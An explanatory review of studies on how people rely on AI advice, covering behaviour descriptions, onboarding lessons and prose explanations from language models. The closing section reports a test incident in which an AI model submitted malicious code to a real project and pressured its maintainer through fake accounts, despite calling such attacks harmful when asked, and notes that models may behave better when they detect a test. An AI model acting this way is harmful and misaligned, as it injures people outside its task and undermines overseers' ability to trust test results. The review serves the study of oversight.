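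The failure with reviews is more surprising. Workers without the AI were right 56% of the time, and the researchers suggest that people who doubted the AI didn't know whether to override it. But a review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who learns that the AI is right 20% of the time on a group of reviews can choose the opposite answer for that group and be right 80% of the time. A worker who did this for both weak groups of reviews and followed the AI on the rest would have judged 26 of the 30 correctly, or 87%. Always following the AI would have given 73%, and every group of workers averaged less than that. Operators may therefore need to be told what to do when the AI is likely to be wrong, as well as how often it is wrong.

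Warnings also seem to have made people rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. On ordinary reviews, workers who saw only the AI's answers were about 14 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and workers who also saw warnings were about 20 points more accurate, judging by the midpoints of the published confidence intervals. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people find an AI more reliable when its errors fall into well-defined groups. They consider the increased reliance the more consistent of the two effects, but report no significant difference on ordinary cases between workers with and without warnings.

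Workers' ratings of the AI's helpfulness and their trust in it did not change significantly. With reviews, workers who saw warnings were at first no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answers, but they improved with practice (p = 0.020).

### Lessons before use

In that experiment, the warning appeared on exactly the cases it applied to. Operators who learn about a failure mode in training have to recognise it themselves later. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of training in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. In an earlier study by members of the same team, participants described in their own words where an AI did unusually well or badly. Only half did so accurately, and those who did performed significantly better than the rest. The researchers therefore developed an algorithm, IntegrAI, to write the descriptions.

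IntegrAI starts with records of how people performed with and without the AI, which show when they relied on it and when they would have done better alone. A neural network represents each case as a point, with similar cases close together. The algorithm then looks for a region of similar cases where people's habits made them less accurate, and where either using or ignoring the AI would prevent the most errors. The region can't be too small or too large, and the same choice should be right for most of the cases in it. After finding one region, the algorithm looks for the next.

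A language model then describes each region in words, based on 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. The algorithm finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for them. For one set of road images, the first description mentioned highways at night in various weather. After two revisions, it also specified that the highway was uncongested, which distinguished these images from images of busy city streets.

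Participants who took lessons had one for each region. They judged an example, saw the AI's answer and learned who was right. They then read a description of the region, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI there, and the accuracy of both people and the AI. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong. All participants, including those who took no lessons, first read a card that gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on a few groups of cases. The comparison therefore measures what the lessons added to the basic behaviour descriptions on the card.

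In one task, participants decided whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. While they worked, some participants saw IntegrAI's recommendations whenever a case fell into one of its regions.

| Condition | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on questions |
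|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), and participants who took them also decided faster. These participants used the AI's answer on 26% of images, compared with 17% for people without lessons, so the lessons did not work simply by making people more suspicious of the AI.

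It is less certain that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples from regions found by a different algorithm, with feedback but no descriptions, and reached 80.4%. This group did not do significantly better than the group with no lessons, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the group with the full lessons did not do significantly better than this one either. IntegrAI was also poor at finding weak spots that the researchers had planted in simulated data. On road images, the regions it found scored 0.02 on a scale where random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Three other algorithms scored no higher than 0.05.

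Recommendations during use did not help. On the multiple-choice questions, people who saw recommendations but took no lessons were about five points less accurate than people who had only the AI, and they took six seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call the drop in accuracy weakly significant, but it did not reach the usual threshold for significance after correction (p = 0.101).

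One possible reason is that these recommendations were also automated advice and could be wrong. On traffic-light images, people who had both lessons and recommendations used the AI's answer 67% of the time and were about as accurate as the AI alone. But people who had only recommendations used it 21% of the time, so the recommendations do not seem to have consistently increased reliance.

### Why the lessons did not help with questions

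Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons why lessons did not improve accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The AI was much more accurate than the participants, and its explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already see when to be careful. The first reason fits the earlier calculation that overriding an AI helps only where it is less accurate than the operator. Someone who would answer barely half of the questions correctly alone may still do best by accepting the AI's answer, even in a subject where they know it is weak.

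In that case, the lessons could have improved people's mental models without improving their answers. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, before and after they studied IntegrAI's descriptions. Eighteen of the people got better at predicting when the AI would be right or wrong (p = 0.0009).

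This is encouraging but weak evidence. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without studying the descriptions. Results also varied widely by subject. Participants' accuracy at predicting the AI's failures rose from 60% to 92% in elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. The researchers think people applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly match them. An accurate description can still mislead operators who misjudge which cases it covers.

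The descriptions may also have been poor. Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by subject or skill to find where several language models did badly, then checked how well automatic methods described those groups. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), IntegrAI's average score never exceeded 3.25. A score of 3 often meant the description omitted something important. A simpler method, giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking it what they had in common, usually did better.

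### Teaching the model's patterns instead

Another option is to teach people how a model makes decisions and let them apply this themselves. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, did this with the hotel reviews that Cabrera and colleagues later used. Some tutorials gave general guidelines, for example that genuine reviews contain more concrete details about rooms and locations. Others showed ten reviews, with the words that most influenced the model highlighted in green for genuine or red for fake. The guidelines resemble a global explanation, while the examples are local explanations chosen to convey the general pattern.

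In the first experiment, 480 people judged 20 new reviews without help from a model. Those who had taken a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, compared with 86.3% for a simple model and 90.9% for a more complex one. All five kinds of tutorial raised average accuracy compared with no training, but the improvement was significant only for guidelines alone and for randomly chosen examples. Participants especially liked the combination of guidelines and examples, which 90% found useful, but it did not make them more accurate than the other tutorials did.

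Interviews with 16 other people suggest why the tutorials helped so little. Participants found the guidelines hard to remember and wanted to consult them while they worked. All 12 who had seen examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a genuine or fake review. Many memorised words, including "Chicago", which the model treated as a sign of a fake.

A second experiment, with another 480 people, added help during the task. Everyone took the combined tutorial first. Red and green highlights raised accuracy to about 70%, while single-colour highlights, which did not show which answer a word supported, made no significant difference. Adding the model's prediction, the guidelines and a statement of the model's accuracy to the red and green highlights did not improve accuracy significantly further. Even with the most help, people did much worse than the model alone. Lai,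 Liu and Tan note that earlier participants had reached similar accuracy with help during the task but only minimal training.

Both experiments show how hard it is for people to apply what they learned about a model's logic during training to later decisions. They provide little evidence on whether knowing that logic helps people foresee the model's errors, because the tutorials didn't cover where the model failed. The model had classified all ten tutorial examples correctly.

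### Reasons for errors can increase trust

Developers could also explain why a system makes errors. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

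An explanation like this can correct underreliance on a good aid, but it can also make people excuse a bad one. It explains why errors happen but not how often. A behaviour description does give the error rate, but the results for ordinary reviews suggest that it too may reassure people about everything it leaves out.

A more recent study, *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), separated warnings from experience. Its 418 participants in the UK saw 15 skin images, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of melanoma, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the estimate. Before they started, one group was told that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's output even though the skin had not changed.

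This warning brought people's ratings of individual predictions closer to the AI's actual performance, but did not reliably do the same for their ratings of the whole system. The set of cases people saw accounted for much more of the variation than what they had learned beforehand, and their judgements did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The warning may have been less useful because it described a general weakness instead of a group of images on which the AI did badly. Ventura and colleagues measured ratings, not decisions, so their results don't show whether the warning would have led people to act on fewer wrong predictions.

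### Failures that nobody has found

Developers can describe only the failures they know about. Stringham and colleagues point out that if the test data contain no examples of a failure, no method can find it there or teach it to users. Such unknown failures matter more if describing one weakness makes people less careful in cases the description doesn't cover.

Suppose operators reject 30% of an AI's wrong outputs. After learning about one weak group, they reject 70% of the wrong outputs in that group but only 20% of the others. If c is the share of all errors that fall in the group, the share of wrong outputs they reject changes by:

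0.4c − 0.1(1 − c)

Operators catch more errors overall only if the known group contains more than 20% of the errors. If it contains only a tenth, they catch fewer than before, although they handle the known group much better.

Real systems can fall on either side of such a threshold. Stringham and colleagues call this share coverage and measured it for two OpenAI models on 49 types of school mathematics problem. They counted a type as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which together contained 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which contained 11% of its errors. The researchers excluded a type with 0% accuracy from these figures as an outlier, although it would probably be the most useful failure to teach.

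Automatic methods can search the available data more widely for groups about which a system is often wrong. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to predict when another model would misjudge whether someone earned more than $80,000. After they balanced the training data between right and wrong predictions, the tree was 66% accurate, so it found some pattern in the errors but missed much of it. They then tested the resulting information on 272 people. One group saw how accurate the AI was "for similar individuals", alongside its overall accuracy of 80%. Other groups saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, only its overall accuracy, only its predictions, or nothing from the AI.

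Both the accuracy for similar individuals and the confidence scores helped people judge when to follow the AI, and the accuracy figures appeared to work only slightly better. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a high figure, which limited how much either kind of information could help. Participants also never learned what made the individuals similar, because the researchers thought the full tree would overwhelm them. They could therefore use the figure for the current case but could not learn a rule for later cases that came without one.

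Fixing a known failure would usually be better than warning people about it, but Cabrera and colleagues argue that this is often difficult, because the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to collect, and correcting one failure can cause others. They see behaviour descriptions as a way to manage known problems in the meantime. Developers would have to repeat their tests and revise the descriptions after each update, because an operator who guards against a weakness that no longer exists will reject good advice.

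## Do these findings apply to language models?

The findings about local explanations mostly apply to language models. When a language model gives reasons for its advice in prose, people often accept more of the advice, but in most experiments they get no better at spotting wrong advice. There is far less evidence about global explanations. None of the experiments below gave overseers a global explanation of a language model, so none compares the two kinds directly.

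### What the two kinds become

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, using patterns it learned in training, and it can explain its individual answers (local explanations) in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies three forms of explanation: highlights, which are feature attributions for the words in the input; natural language explanations, which give reasons in prose; and chains of thought, or reasoning traces, which are steps the model writes before it answers.

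Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole application, refuses applicant B and gives B's high debt as the reason. The loan officer can see from the file that B's debt is high, but not that it led to the refusal. In the formula, the −12 points for debt were part of the sum that produced the score. The language model's reason is further output, and the model might have written the same sentence if something else in the file, such as B's address, had led to the refusal. The officer could test the reason by lowering the debt in a copy of the file and running the model again.

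Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, point out that the same text-generating process produces a model's recommendation and its rationale. They therefore treat the rationale as a plausible narrative that gives no real insight into the model's workings. A reasoning trace is somewhat more likely to be faithful, because the model writes it before the answer and the answer can depend on it, but it may still omit something that influenced the answer. Fidelity is also hard to measure, and part of Sun's thesis examines whether existing measures of it are reliable for reasoning traces.

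A developer can guarantee that an explanation has some fidelity by restricting what the system uses. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a design in which one part of a system selects pieces of the input and another part makes the prediction from them. If the second part receives nothing else, the selected pieces contain everything about the case that the prediction could depend on, but they don't show how the system used them.

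No formula or list of rules covers a whole language model, so overseers who want a global explanation have only partial substitutes. Documentation describes how the developer trained the model and its intended use. Some developers also publish the values they want a model to follow, but the model may fall short of them. Summaries of tested behaviour report what the model did in chosen situations but do not explain how it decides. Research on a model's internal workings comes closest to a global explanation in the original sense, because it describes the model's computation, but each finding usually covers only a small part of the model.

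The same model can also behave differently when a company gives it different instructions or tools, so an accurate document about the model may still be a poor guide to the product an overseer is using.

### Prose reasons for used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. For each of 16 listings, participants saw photographs, technical details and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read the model's reasons.

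People accepted 74.6% of the right advice when it came with reasons and 69.9% when it didn't (p = 0.007). They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with reasons and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.515). Reasons raised the share of correct decisions from about 62% to 65%. As in the earlier experiments with charts and boxes, local explanations reduced underreliance and left overreliance about the same.

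Both groups would have done better, reaching 75%, if they had always followed the advice. Across the whole experiment, participants went against the model in 30.5% of decisions, and the advice was right in about two thirds of those cases. The researchers excluded professional car dealers, who might have made better use of the reasons.

Half of the participants also saw two extra verdicts, one that the model had reached from the photographs alone and one from the technical details alone. Mishra and colleagues expected conflicting verdicts to make people more cautious, but the conflict didn't change their decisions. Agreement made people more willing to accept the advice, which was a mistake because the researchers had arranged for the advice to be equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not.

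The extra verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040). Whether such a display improves decisions overall depends on how often the model is right. If p is the model's accuracy, the share of correct decisions changes by:

0.049p − 0.061(1 − p)

This is a gain of about two percentage points at 75% accuracy, but a loss below about 55%. These figures depend on people reacting the same way to a less accurate model, which they might not do if they noticed its mistakes.

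### More persuasive wording

Developers can instruct a language model to argue more or less forcefully for the same answer, which they can't do with a bar chart. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), with 320 people and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. They saw the model's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. For the persuasive version, the researchers told the model to decide first and then argue for its decision, so its explanation justified the decision after the fact.

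The text appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it had finished. This makes the results more informative than those of the student dropout study, in which many people barely read the explanations. Participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right. Even so, no style made them noticeably more or less accurate than the prediction alone did (p = 0.44).

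Neutral explanations led people to follow the model more often than the prediction alone did (p = 0.03). The increase seemed to level off when the wording was extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, and those explanations also slowed people down. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones, so neutral wording does not protect against overreliance.

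About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the model, as were 31% of those who saw neutral explanations and 23% and 24% of those who saw the two persuasive styles. These differences were not significant, and since each person made only 20 decisions, some will have beaten the model by luck.

### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), prose explanations made no significant difference to people's reliance on a language model. The 208 participants saw eight claims, one of which was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model, gave each claim a verdict of true or false and a certainty score. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons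 for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between two sources. Everyone could open the two documents on which the model had based its verdict.

| What participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

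Participants who had a written explanation opened fewer documents, and some appear to have treated it as a summary, so the explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. But these participants did not use significantly more of the wrong verdicts. Several people reported that a mismatch between the explanation and the documents had helped them notice an error.

Warren and colleagues conclude that prose need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made an answer easy to check. But every group had the documents, so the study can't show that access to them prevented overreliance. The task also made caution easy, because anyone with a vague doubt could choose more research without deciding whether the claim was true. People who have to commit to an answer may accept more errors.

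The certainty score had a clearer effect than the explanations. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 46.5% of the others, although the researchers had selected the claims so that the model was right equally often in both cases. As with the matching verdicts on cars, people relied on a cue that seemed informative but didn't indicate whether the model was right.

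### Screening ideas for MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In 3,002 decisions, 228 evaluators judged whether 48 entries to a health equity competition should go through to the next round. They worked without AI, with recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators more likely to comply with the model, but their decisions were no better than with recommendations alone.

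In the earlier version of the paper, evaluators who had read a rationale followed the model 12 percentage points more often when it recommended rejecting an entry on a criterion that called for personal judgement. A rationale made no significant difference when the criterion was factual. The result was similar for experts and non-experts. A likely reason for the difference between criteria is that evaluators could check a factual objection against the application, but could check a judgement only against their own opinion.

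Mouse movements were weak evidence that some people did use rationales critically. Evaluators who clicked more on the model's factual objections were more likely to overrule them, especially when the objections came with a rationale. But closer reading may not have caused the disagreement, since people who already disagreed may have looked for support for their view.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether AI advice with explanations was better than no advice. In the 2025 conference paper, evaluators in both AI groups did better than those working alone. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions, and rationales led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. In both versions, evaluators followed the AI more often when it gave rationales,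 but did no better than with recommendations alone. The expert panel's judgment is also a less certain standard than a sale price or a diagnosis, particularly for unconventional ideas. MIT Solve itself warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss such ideas.

### Reasoning traces for radiologists

The most favourable result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

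| Format | Accuracy of GPT-4 | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it.

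The model itself was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, which is a simpler explanation for part of the gain. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, radiologists who saw the reasoning were 94.0% accurate, compared with 89.6% for the diagnosis alone, and the reasoning had no significant effect. However, this comparison leaves out many of the cases in which the format could have mattered, and a separate analysis that allowed for the model's errors still favoured the reasoning (p = 0.016).

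The ranked list had the worst results when the model's diagnosis was wrong, even though doctors routinely consider several diagnoses in this way. The comparison is rough because the model made only four to seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases. Still, including alternatives in an explanation doesn't necessarily make people more willing to choose one.

Expertise probably affects how much harm written explanations can do. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the AI's answer alone. Many explanations described features that were hard to make out in the picture, so people without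 training could not tell whether those features were there.

Doctors in that study resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Written explanations did not make them significantly more accurate than the AI's answer alone, and the measured gain was smaller (17.7% versus 25.8%). But with the explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy better, which could help a doctor decide when to ask a colleague. The difference between the two groups fits the argument by Chen, Feng and colleagues that an explanation can reveal an error only to someone who knows something about the task.

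### Predicting a model's next answer

An overseer who reads hundreds of a model's explanations may come to expect certain behaviour from it. Yanda Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether such expectations would be correct. In their example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation misdescribes the model, even though both answers are right.

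The researchers generated related questions of this kind and compared the models' answers with what people would infer from the explanations. The two often differed for the models of the time, including GPT-4. Explanations that people found plausible were no more useful for predicting the models' answers than other explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like would not necessarily make it more predictable.

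The eagle example also shows why global and local explanations are harder to tell apart in prose. The model produced a general statement, "All birds can fly", to justify one answer. The statement reads like a rule the model follows, as the rules in Cau and Spano's loan experiment did. But those rules had to meet a minimum accuracy, and no similar requirement ensures that a model's sentence matches its behaviour.

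People also generalise from answers alone. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people changed their expectations of a model on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not always follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. For instance, a strong answer on a difficult topic could encourage someone to rely on the model for an easier question that it gets wrong.

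Both studies tested models several generations old, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models. Later research suggests that explanations can still inflate people's expectations. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Steyvers and others in which people overestimated a language model's accuracy when its answers came with explanations.

Prose can improve people's understanding when it describes accurate information. In another 2025 experiment that Marusich and colleagues summarise, Martens and others used language models to turn the feature attributions of a different AI system into short stories. People who read the stories understood that system's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw attributions, though they agreed with its decisions about as often. The language models were putting into words information from a method designed to measure what had influenced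 the system's output.

The more promising evidence on helping people foresee errors comes from descriptions of a model's behaviour. Stringham and colleagues tested such descriptions of GPT-3.5, but the descriptions misled people in some subjects.

### When a model's general answers don't match its actions

Overseers can also ask a language model how it would behave or what it considers wrong. The answers resemble a global explanation because they describe the model's general behavior, but they too are generated text and may not predict what the model will do.

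The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. It later replayed the scenario many times to find out why the model had acted this way. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the results.

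In some replays, the researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not make it attack less often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. An overseer who had read only those answers would have had good reason to expect the model not to attack.

The answers may have been true. The model may have classified the attack correctly and still carried it out, just as a credit model could contain accurate information about debt that has little effect on its score. To predict the action, an overseer would need to know how much weight the model gives to harm while pursuing a goal, which a question about harm alone doesn't reveal.

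The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so it doesn't show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. Human overseers also made no predictions in the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also more often generated text saying they were being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a summary of its behaviour in tests will make it look safer than it is.
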